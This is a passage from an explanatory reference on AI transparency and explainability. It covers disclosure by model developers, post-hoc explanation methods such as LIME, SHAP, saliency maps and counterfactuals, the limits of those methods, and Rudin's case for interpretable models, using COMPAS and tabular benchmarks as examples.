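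Without the training data, outsiders can't check whether it included the test questions. Chae and colleagues also point out that developers often train one model on text or feedback from another, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that downloads the new model can't tell whether its pattern of refusing requests came from the older one.

Open weights also leave out the system around the model. A chatbot usually has hidden instructions, filters that block some requests, and sometimes software that chooses which of several models answers. A company that hosts an open model may store its weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can affect the answers. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. An auditor who tests downloaded weights therefore may not have tested the service customers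 use.

A company that releases weights does not always disclose much else. The five open-weight developers in the 2025 transparency index scored higher on average than the eight others. But the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives DeepSeek 32 points, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, all for open-weight models. Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of its flagship model.

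### Does disclosure change what developers do?

The people who promoted these practices hoped to change how dataset creators and companies behave. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, so they could spot problems in time to change their plans. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, a founder of the index, hoped that a public ranking would motivate companies to become more transparent.

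For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 74% agreed. These companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share that agreed to submit a report later fell to 30%.

Companies became more open about one subject in 2025, how they protect model weights from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had made commitments on this to the Biden administration had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

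This is mostly evidence that companies can be persuaded to disclose information by asking them for it. A company may describe security measures it has had for years, which doesn't make its model any harder to steal. Wan and colleagues see the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. But all three sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand this information anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that were not scored. Wan and colleagues expect more from the law, since the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

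In a more direct example of changed conduct, companies improved their face analysis software after two outsiders, Buolamwini and Gebru, tested it and published the error rates.

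## Can an explanation added afterwards tell us why a model made a decision?

A lender that cannot interpret its own model can use a second program to explain each decision after the model has made it. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. It usually contains some real information about the model, but less than most readers would assume, and popular methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Post-hoc explanations work best as leads to investigate further, or as answers to a single precise question.

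### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated rule may look simple close to one particular case. To explain why a model classed a film review as negative, LIME takes these steps:

1. List the words in the review. (For a photo, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead.)
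2. Make thousands of copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance.
5. Choose a small number of words, say ten, and fit a linear formula to the scores, with one coefficient for each word. The best fit has the smallest total of squared errors, after multiplying each error by its copy's weight.

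The coefficients are the explanation. If "dull" has a coefficient of 0.3, the word adds about 0.3 to the score for "negative" in texts close to this review.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that the right explanation was already known. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but people mostly want explanations for models that are too complicated to check this way.

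LIME's inventors pointed out two other ways it can fail. If a model classes sepia photos as "retro", no patch of the photo explains the decision, because every patch is sepia. And if the model's rule bends sharply even near the case in question, no linear formula will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to the randomness in its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a later study of LIME, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

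### Dividing a score among the inputs

A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount the winnings grow when that player joins the team, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its score. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a certain class of methods, only one way of dividing the score has a set of properties they considered desirable.

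Suppose a lender's model uses only income and payment history, and predicts that an applicant has a 0.80 risk of default. SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict from income alone, but the model can't run with an input missing. So SHAP keeps the applicant's income, fills in payment histories from a group of reference applicants, and averages the model's predictions. The reference group could be the people the lender has approved or everyone who has applied.

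| What SHAP keeps from the applicant | Average risk, compared with approved applicants | Average risk, compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payment history only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Both inputs | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the comparison with approved applicants, adding income first raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding it after payment history raises the risk by 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.80. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.30. Payment history raises the risk by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, which is the gap between this applicant's risk and the average for the reference group.

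In the comparison with all applicants, income adds 0.10 in either order and payment history adds 0.30. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but payment history is now the main reason for the high score. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different gaps. An applicant who receives only the ranking can't tell which gap it explains.

For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

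φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average score when SHAP keeps only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference as long as the data follow the same distribution as the training data. That may settle which sample of past applicants to use, but not whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, who are a different population.

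SHAP's explanations also depend on how it fills in missing inputs. If it picks values without regard to the inputs it keeps, it may create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of loan payments. It could instead pick only values that fit the inputs it keeps, but these are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Many variants handle this differently. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe Shapley values as the de facto standard for dividing a score among inputs, but find little consensus on which variant to use.

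Two runs of the same variant can also give different answers. A model with 16 inputs has 65,536 possible sets of inputs, so practical tools try only some of them and use a limited sample of reference records. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP with five different samples of 100 records, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. In one example, a model confidently refused someone a loan. With the model and the applicant's data unchanged, one run gave the top three reasons as the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while another gave savings, the state of the person's checking account and credit history.

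Hwang and colleagues found such changes across several datasets and types of model. Larger samples can help, but they take more computing time. Even with 100 records, one run covering 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a data-centre chip. Summarising the reference records into clusters made the runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those based on all the training data.

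### Highlighting the pixels that matter

For images, many explanations are saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to have mattered. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, a program with white-box access calculates how quickly the score for "bird" would change if the pixel changed slightly, and shows the pixels with the strongest effects in bright colours.

These maps often look noisy, so researchers developed alternatives. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network to measure the effect of larger regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

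A map that neatly outlines a bird looks convincing, but a program that finds edges in photos could draw a similar outline without using the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this problem. (One of the colleagues was Moritz Hardt, who had co-organised the 2014 workshop.)

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that shows what it learned should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

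In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. But the map also shows whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", and this information became unrelated to that in the original map almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

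*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Adebayo and colleagues' test is therefore a weaker reason to reject guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

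### Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists a 2017 article by Wachter and colleagues among the influential works on this approach.

For example, the lender using the three-weight formula from the start of this reference refused someone who earned 50,000 and had missed two payments, because their z was −0.8 and approval requires z above zero. The same person would have got the loan with an income just over 70,000, or with one missed payment instead of two, which would have raised z to 0.1. The lender could truthfully explain the refusal by citing either the income or the missed payments.

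With a complicated model, a program has to search for a small change that reverses the decision. Somebody has to decide what counts as small, because the formula doesn't determine whether an extra 20,000 of income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. That decision also depends on what the applicant can do, since nobody can undo a missed payment.

Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the changed application. This is an advantage over a list of important inputs, but a counterfactual covers only the change it describes. A complicated model might approve the applicant at 71,000 and refuse them at 75,000. And if the lender retrains its model before the applicant earns more, the advice may no longer hold.

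### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described two conflicting explanations, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted towards granting it.

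Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several that use gradients. They used each method to rank the importance of seven facts about criminal defendants that a neural network used to predict a risk rating. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were broadly opposite for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

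For images, agreement between the methods depended on whether they ranked patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which both used patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both used pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation tools, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

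*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that two methods can disagree in this way and both be correct, because they define the absence of an input differently, as the comparison of approved applicants with all applicants showed. The user still has to know which definition suits the question.

One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't establish that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

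### A limit on what attributions can show

A refused applicant who sees that income had a large effect will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions may be no more reliable than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score for the reference group. It is linear if each input gets the value it would get on its own whenever the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs.

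Suppose a model predicts default from income alone, gives an applicant a risk of 0.50, and gives the reference group an average risk of 0.30. Completeness requires the value assigned to income to be 0.20, whether a small pay rise would lower the applicant's predicted risk or raise it. Two models can differ in this way and still have the same average, because differences in their predictions near the applicant's income can be offset by differences at incomes far from it.

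The proof extends this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any SHAP value, there is a model that has both, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. Suppose a test uses only SHAP values to detect models in which a pay rise would hurt, and it catches each such model with a probability of at least 90%. The theorem implies that, for some harmless models, the test gives a false alarm with a probability of at least 90%, or arbitrarily close to it. In the worst case, the test is therefore no better than ignoring the values and raising the alarm at random 90% of the time.

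To check whether a worst-case theorem matters for the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 examples per network, they tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the model's score, and if the score was sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by changing the input by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

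The theorem doesn't apply to simple linear models, where these methods give the right answer. Gradients are also reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly on many altered inputs. In their example, the model has ten inputs and its score can't change faster than they do. About 20,000 queries would show whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the score by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A bank can run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant rarely can.

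### Three ways to measure faithfulness

If methods disagree, it would help to measure which explanation is most faithful. Unfortunately, the measures disagree as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common ones:

- Infidelity: alter the input in various ways, use the explanation to predict how much the score will change each time, and average the squared errors. Lower is better.
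- Sufficiency: keep only the inputs that the explanation names as important, and see how far the score falls. A smaller fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness: remove only the inputs that the explanation names, and see how far the score falls. A larger fall is better.

The example is a model with four inputs that gives a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In each explanation below, every input gets a value, and the two inputs with the highest values count as important.

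| Explanation | Values for inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each input, so it has the best possible infidelity. But inputs 1 and 2 do very little without inputs 3 and 4, and keeping only the first two leaves a score of 1. Removing inputs 3 and 4 therefore eliminates nearly the whole score, which makes C the best explanation by comprehensiveness. From best to worst, infidelity ranks the explanations A, B, C and comprehensiveness ranks them C, B, A, while sufficiency ranks B first.

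None of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete because it requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour without specifying which behaviour. A list of important inputs, for example, could mean that the decision depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. Whoever measures faithfulness has to choose between these meanings first and justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

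### How one bank proposed to choose its reasons

US lenders have to tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine one method for choosing these reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons given to the applicant.

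The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the method with a very favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile for every input, though they also discussed others. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the cut-off for approval. The letter is supposed to explain why the applicant didn't qualify, and an applicant can fall well short of an excellent borrower on a factor that had little to do with missing that cut-off.

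Factors that work together are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score (measured in log-odds, like z in the lending formula), but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use. A letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

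But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would improve the applicant's score by the full 4 points, more than fixing either problem in the letter would. And if the record of heavy credit use was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the score would improve if that factor alone changed. This fails in a different case, where the model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present and the applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem would get any of the blame. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in both cases, but they want lenders to explain why their way of dividing the blame suits the purpose of the letter.

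### Do explanations help people?

People use explanations to judge whether to trust a model, to correct it, or to make better decisions with its help. There is stronger evidence that explanations help people find flaws in a model than that they improve individual decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations for the same photos, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

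They also tested people with no training in machine learning, using a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist. It was 94% accurate on test posts from the same collection, but LIME showed it relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers. On ordinary web pages about religion, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Online workers read the explanations and marked words the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, with each series of edits taking about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

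Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud detection software company Feedzai, tested explanations in a setting closer to everyday work. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some on real financial transactions and others on public data about credit, income and health. Participants saw the model's score, sometimes with an explanation based on one of eight Shapley variants, and judged whether the case was risky. The researchers assigned the variants at random and kept the layout of the explanations the same.

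None of the eight variants of Shapley values that the study tested improved participants' performance, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident. This is a problem when a reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes. The usual measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, also predicted poorly which explanations people would find clear. The study didn't test other methods, so it doesn't show whether counterfactuals would have helped more.

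Krishna and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also gave reasons for caution. In one, data scientists misunderstood explanation tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. In the other, people were worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly easy to interpret.

The tasks may explain much of why these results differ. The husky classifier had one flaw that affected every photo, and anyone who knows what a wolf looks like can see that snow is irrelevant. A fraud analyst has to judge each transaction separately, and learning that the amount raised the model's score doesn't tell the analyst whether that payment was fraudulent.

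### Debugging and other narrow uses

Explanations are easiest to defend as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with their diagnoses. A model trained on it could score well in tests but be useless for new patients. Its developers might never notice the problem from the predictions, but they would if they saw "patient ID" near the top of a list of the model's most important inputs. They could then remove the ID numbers, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls.

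A developer can still use an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because a bad lead wastes only the time it takes to test it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* therefore treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Someone who receives a refusal letter is in a much weaker position, because they usually can't rerun the model and the lender chose the method that produced the reasons. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research showing that people can deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

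An explanation can still be useful to outsiders if the institution states exactly what the explanation means. A lender could say, for example, that its letters compare each refused applicant with people it only just approved, and that it has rerun the model to confirm that the changes suggested in the letters would have led to approval. An auditor with access to the model could check both statements.

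## Would it be better to use only models that people can read?

A lender with an interpretable model doesn't need a second program to explain its decisions, because anyone can follow the model's rule. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions should use such models for high-stakes decisions whenever they are as accurate as the alternatives. They often are when the decisions are based on tables of data, though recent comparisons show that interpretable models can be less accurate than Rudin suggests. For images, speech and language, nobody has an interpretable model that comes close to the accuracy of the best opaque ones.

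### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated to follow or its owner keeps it secret. The case against using one for decisions such as bail or medical treatment has five premises.

1. Explanations added afterwards must sometimes be wrong. One that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, and the institution could use the copy instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads one person in ten.
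2. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map can highlight the same pixels to explain why a photo shows a husky and why it might show a flute.
3. People often have to combine a score with facts that aren't in the database. A judge can't do this sensibly without knowing what the score already includes.
4. Complicated models are easy to misuse. If a form has 130 answers and each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.
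5. When the data are structured and the inputs mean something to people, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

The first premise is a weaker objection to counterfactual explanations, because a counterfactual can be exactly true of the one change it describes. The fourth premise also applies to simple models, though mistakes in them are easier to find. In California, for example, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after being released.

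The fifth premise matters most. If a readable model missed more cancers than an opaque one, a hospital would have to weigh the harm to patients against the first four premises.

Rudin's support for readable models comes partly from experience. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

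### What a readable model looks like

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, applied in order until one fits. Here is a complete one, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
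3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least five cases in every thousand. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups at once. It can then prove that no other list does better by this measure.

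Scoring systems add and subtract small whole numbers. One that Rudin helped to develop adds points for past arrests and for being 18 to 24 on release from prison, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. If the total is s, the predicted risk of another arrest within three years is 1/(1 + e^−(s − 1)), the same kind of formula as in the lending example. A 22-year-old with no past arrests scores 1, which gives a risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which gives 11.9%.

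A generalised additive model replaces each weight in the lending formula with a curve:

z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments).

The first missed payment can then count for more than the fifth, and a person can still check each curve on a graph. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as contour maps. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are a widely used type.

Readable models make bad rules easier to spot. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put patients with asthma in danger. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have objected at once.

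### COMPAS, a secret score

COMPAS is a set of scores that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), has kept the formula secret. Experts designed COMPAS from criminological research, so it isn't a learned model. Rudin thinks people could probably understand the formula if they were allowed to see it.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis argued that using a secret formula violated due process because a defendant could not challenge its scientific validity.

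The state's supreme court disagreed in July 2016. Defendants cannot review how COMPAS calculates risk, but they can challenge the resulting scores, according to the summary of the ruling in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court also required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn that the owner had withheld the method.

It is hard to challenge a score without the formula. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a mistake in a COMPAS form. He noticed it only afterwards, and couldn't prove that it had changed his score.

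In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the formula from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Broward County. Northpointe's practitioner guide described the violent crime score as a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest and three sub-scores, but did not give the weights. If that were right, each year of age would lower the score by the same amount.

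The researchers tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people on their first arrest with no other answers that raised the score, so they should differ only because of age. Plotted against age, the scores formed a curve instead of the expected straight line. The researchers estimated that each additional year lowered the score by 0.205 up to age 22, by 0.070 from then to about 35, and by 0.025 after 48.

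They could not recover the rest. They had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and after subtracting the effect of age, they found no clear link between the general score and criminal history. They also couldn't tell whether a surprising score was a mistake or an intended result, as with one person who had 28 earlier charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible score for violence.

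The shape of the age curve mattered because ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias, based partly on a statistical model that assumed the curve was a straight line. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so an error about age could look like an effect of race. For every model of the scores that used race, Rudin and colleagues found one without race that was almost as accurate. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history, but only Northpointe could confirm this. ProPublica had also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and that finding does not depend on the age curve.

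Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was "informal" and that the agencies using COMPAS had full access to the scoring process. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered that this access did not extend to the person being scored. They welcomed the company's plan to publish the model under a patent.

### Four lines against COMPAS

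Rule lists from CORELS predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) split the Broward County data into ten parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. That difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests. CORELS had the advantage of training on cases from the same county.

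Critics often describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study that had matched COMPAS with a two-question scale, equivant said that the risk score uses six inputs and that most of the questionnaire assesses people's needs. Rudin and colleagues later reported that the violence score uses up to 26 questionnaire items. Much of the disagreement may be about whether to count sub-scores or the answers behind them. With 26 answers, the chance of at least one typing error falls from 73% to 23%.

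The company also argued that a simple scale with equal accuracy confirms that COMPAS works. That may be true, but it gives a court no reason to prefer the secret version.

Both methods are wrong about a third of the time, and both predict arrests, which aren't the same as crimes. The rule list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Rudin and colleagues value it as an example of a rule that people can criticise because they can see it, but they don't recommend using it. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn against treating good results on this dataset as evidence about criminal justice.

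### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Suppose a lender tests three models on 1,000 past borrowers. A model with thousands of decision trees makes 212 mistakes, a rule list based on income and missed payments makes 215, and a scoring system based on savings and time in a job makes 214. If the lender ignores differences of less than one percentage point, all three are equally good.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a chosen class whose error is within a small amount ε of the best model's. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and the statistician Leo Breiman first applied it to models in 2001. With ten inputs and decision trees up to four levels deep, the set may contain over a trillion trees, according to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025).

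Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why a large set of about equally accurate models makes it more likely that one of them is simple. Some outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, two borrowers with identical records may take out the same loan, and only one may repay it. A complicated model can fit such accidents in the training data, but this doesn't help it predict whether new borrowers will repay, so many different models are about equally accurate.

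The next step assumes that every complicated model has a simple one nearby that makes almost the same predictions, much as a smooth curve can follow a slightly wavy one. If the Rashomon set includes a complicated model and everything near it, it must also include a simple one. If it includes several such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it includes at least as many simple models.

This argument fails if the simple models can't imitate the complicated ones, or if the outcomes involve little chance. A lender can get a rough idea of the size of the Rashomon set by trying several very different algorithms. Similar scores suggest a large set, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), though they don't prove that it contains a simple model. Researchers can now also search for the simple models directly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents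 an algorithm that regularly finds almost all the small decision trees in a Rashomon set.

A large set of equally accurate models also limits what any explanation can show. The lender's rule list might refuse someone for missing payments when the scoring system would have approved them. A letter giving the missed payments as the reason would be faithful to the rule list, but the lender could have chosen an equally accurate model that gave the person a loan. The rule list also doesn't show that missed payments cause defaults. Breiman made the same point about statisticians who fit different models to the same data and draw different conclusions about nature.

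### How much accuracy readable models lose

Recent comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) favour simple models less than the COMPAS example does. Many use TabArena, a set of 51 datasets with a public ranking. TabArena gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. A method rated 400 points higher than another should beat it about 91% of the time.

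In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), linear models scored 1,033 and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1,483. TabFM, a neural network trained in advance for use on many different tables, had the top score of 1,883. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on TabArena data, and the best version of an EBM had an average rank of 65.

Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins. TabArena also measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, and for that EBM the average gap was 16%. If an EBM made 200 mistakes, a gap of that size would mean the best method made about 167. The average gap for TabPFN-v2, an older neural network in the middle of the ranking, was 11%.

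These averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, although a decision tree scored 0.932. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, scored within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, and was sometimes slightly ahead.

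One explanation is that some outcomes depend on combinations of many inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy in these cases but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

The choice of readable model matters as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at yes-or-no predictions. The study didn't measure the gap between readable and opaque models, but it does suggest that a lender who gets poor results from one readable method should try others before giving up.

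Rudin claims only that simple models are as good as complex ones on problems where chance plays a large part. Loans and arrests are plausible examples, but TabArena's averages cover many other kinds of problem. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain credit models, Rudin's team entered an additive model instead of a black box with an explanation added. The entry won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the two approaches on that data.

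Rudin proposes two rules for institutions. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The weaker rule suits the evidence better, because nobody can tell in advance how much accuracy a particular lender or hospital would lose by switching to an interpretable model. Either rule would have drawbacks, since readable models can take more computing time and expertise to build, and companies would find it harder to charge for a formula that anyone could copy.

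### When a simple type of model is hard to read

Two years before Rudin's article, Lipton questioned what "interpretable" means. It might mean that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians understand how the training algorithm behaves. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

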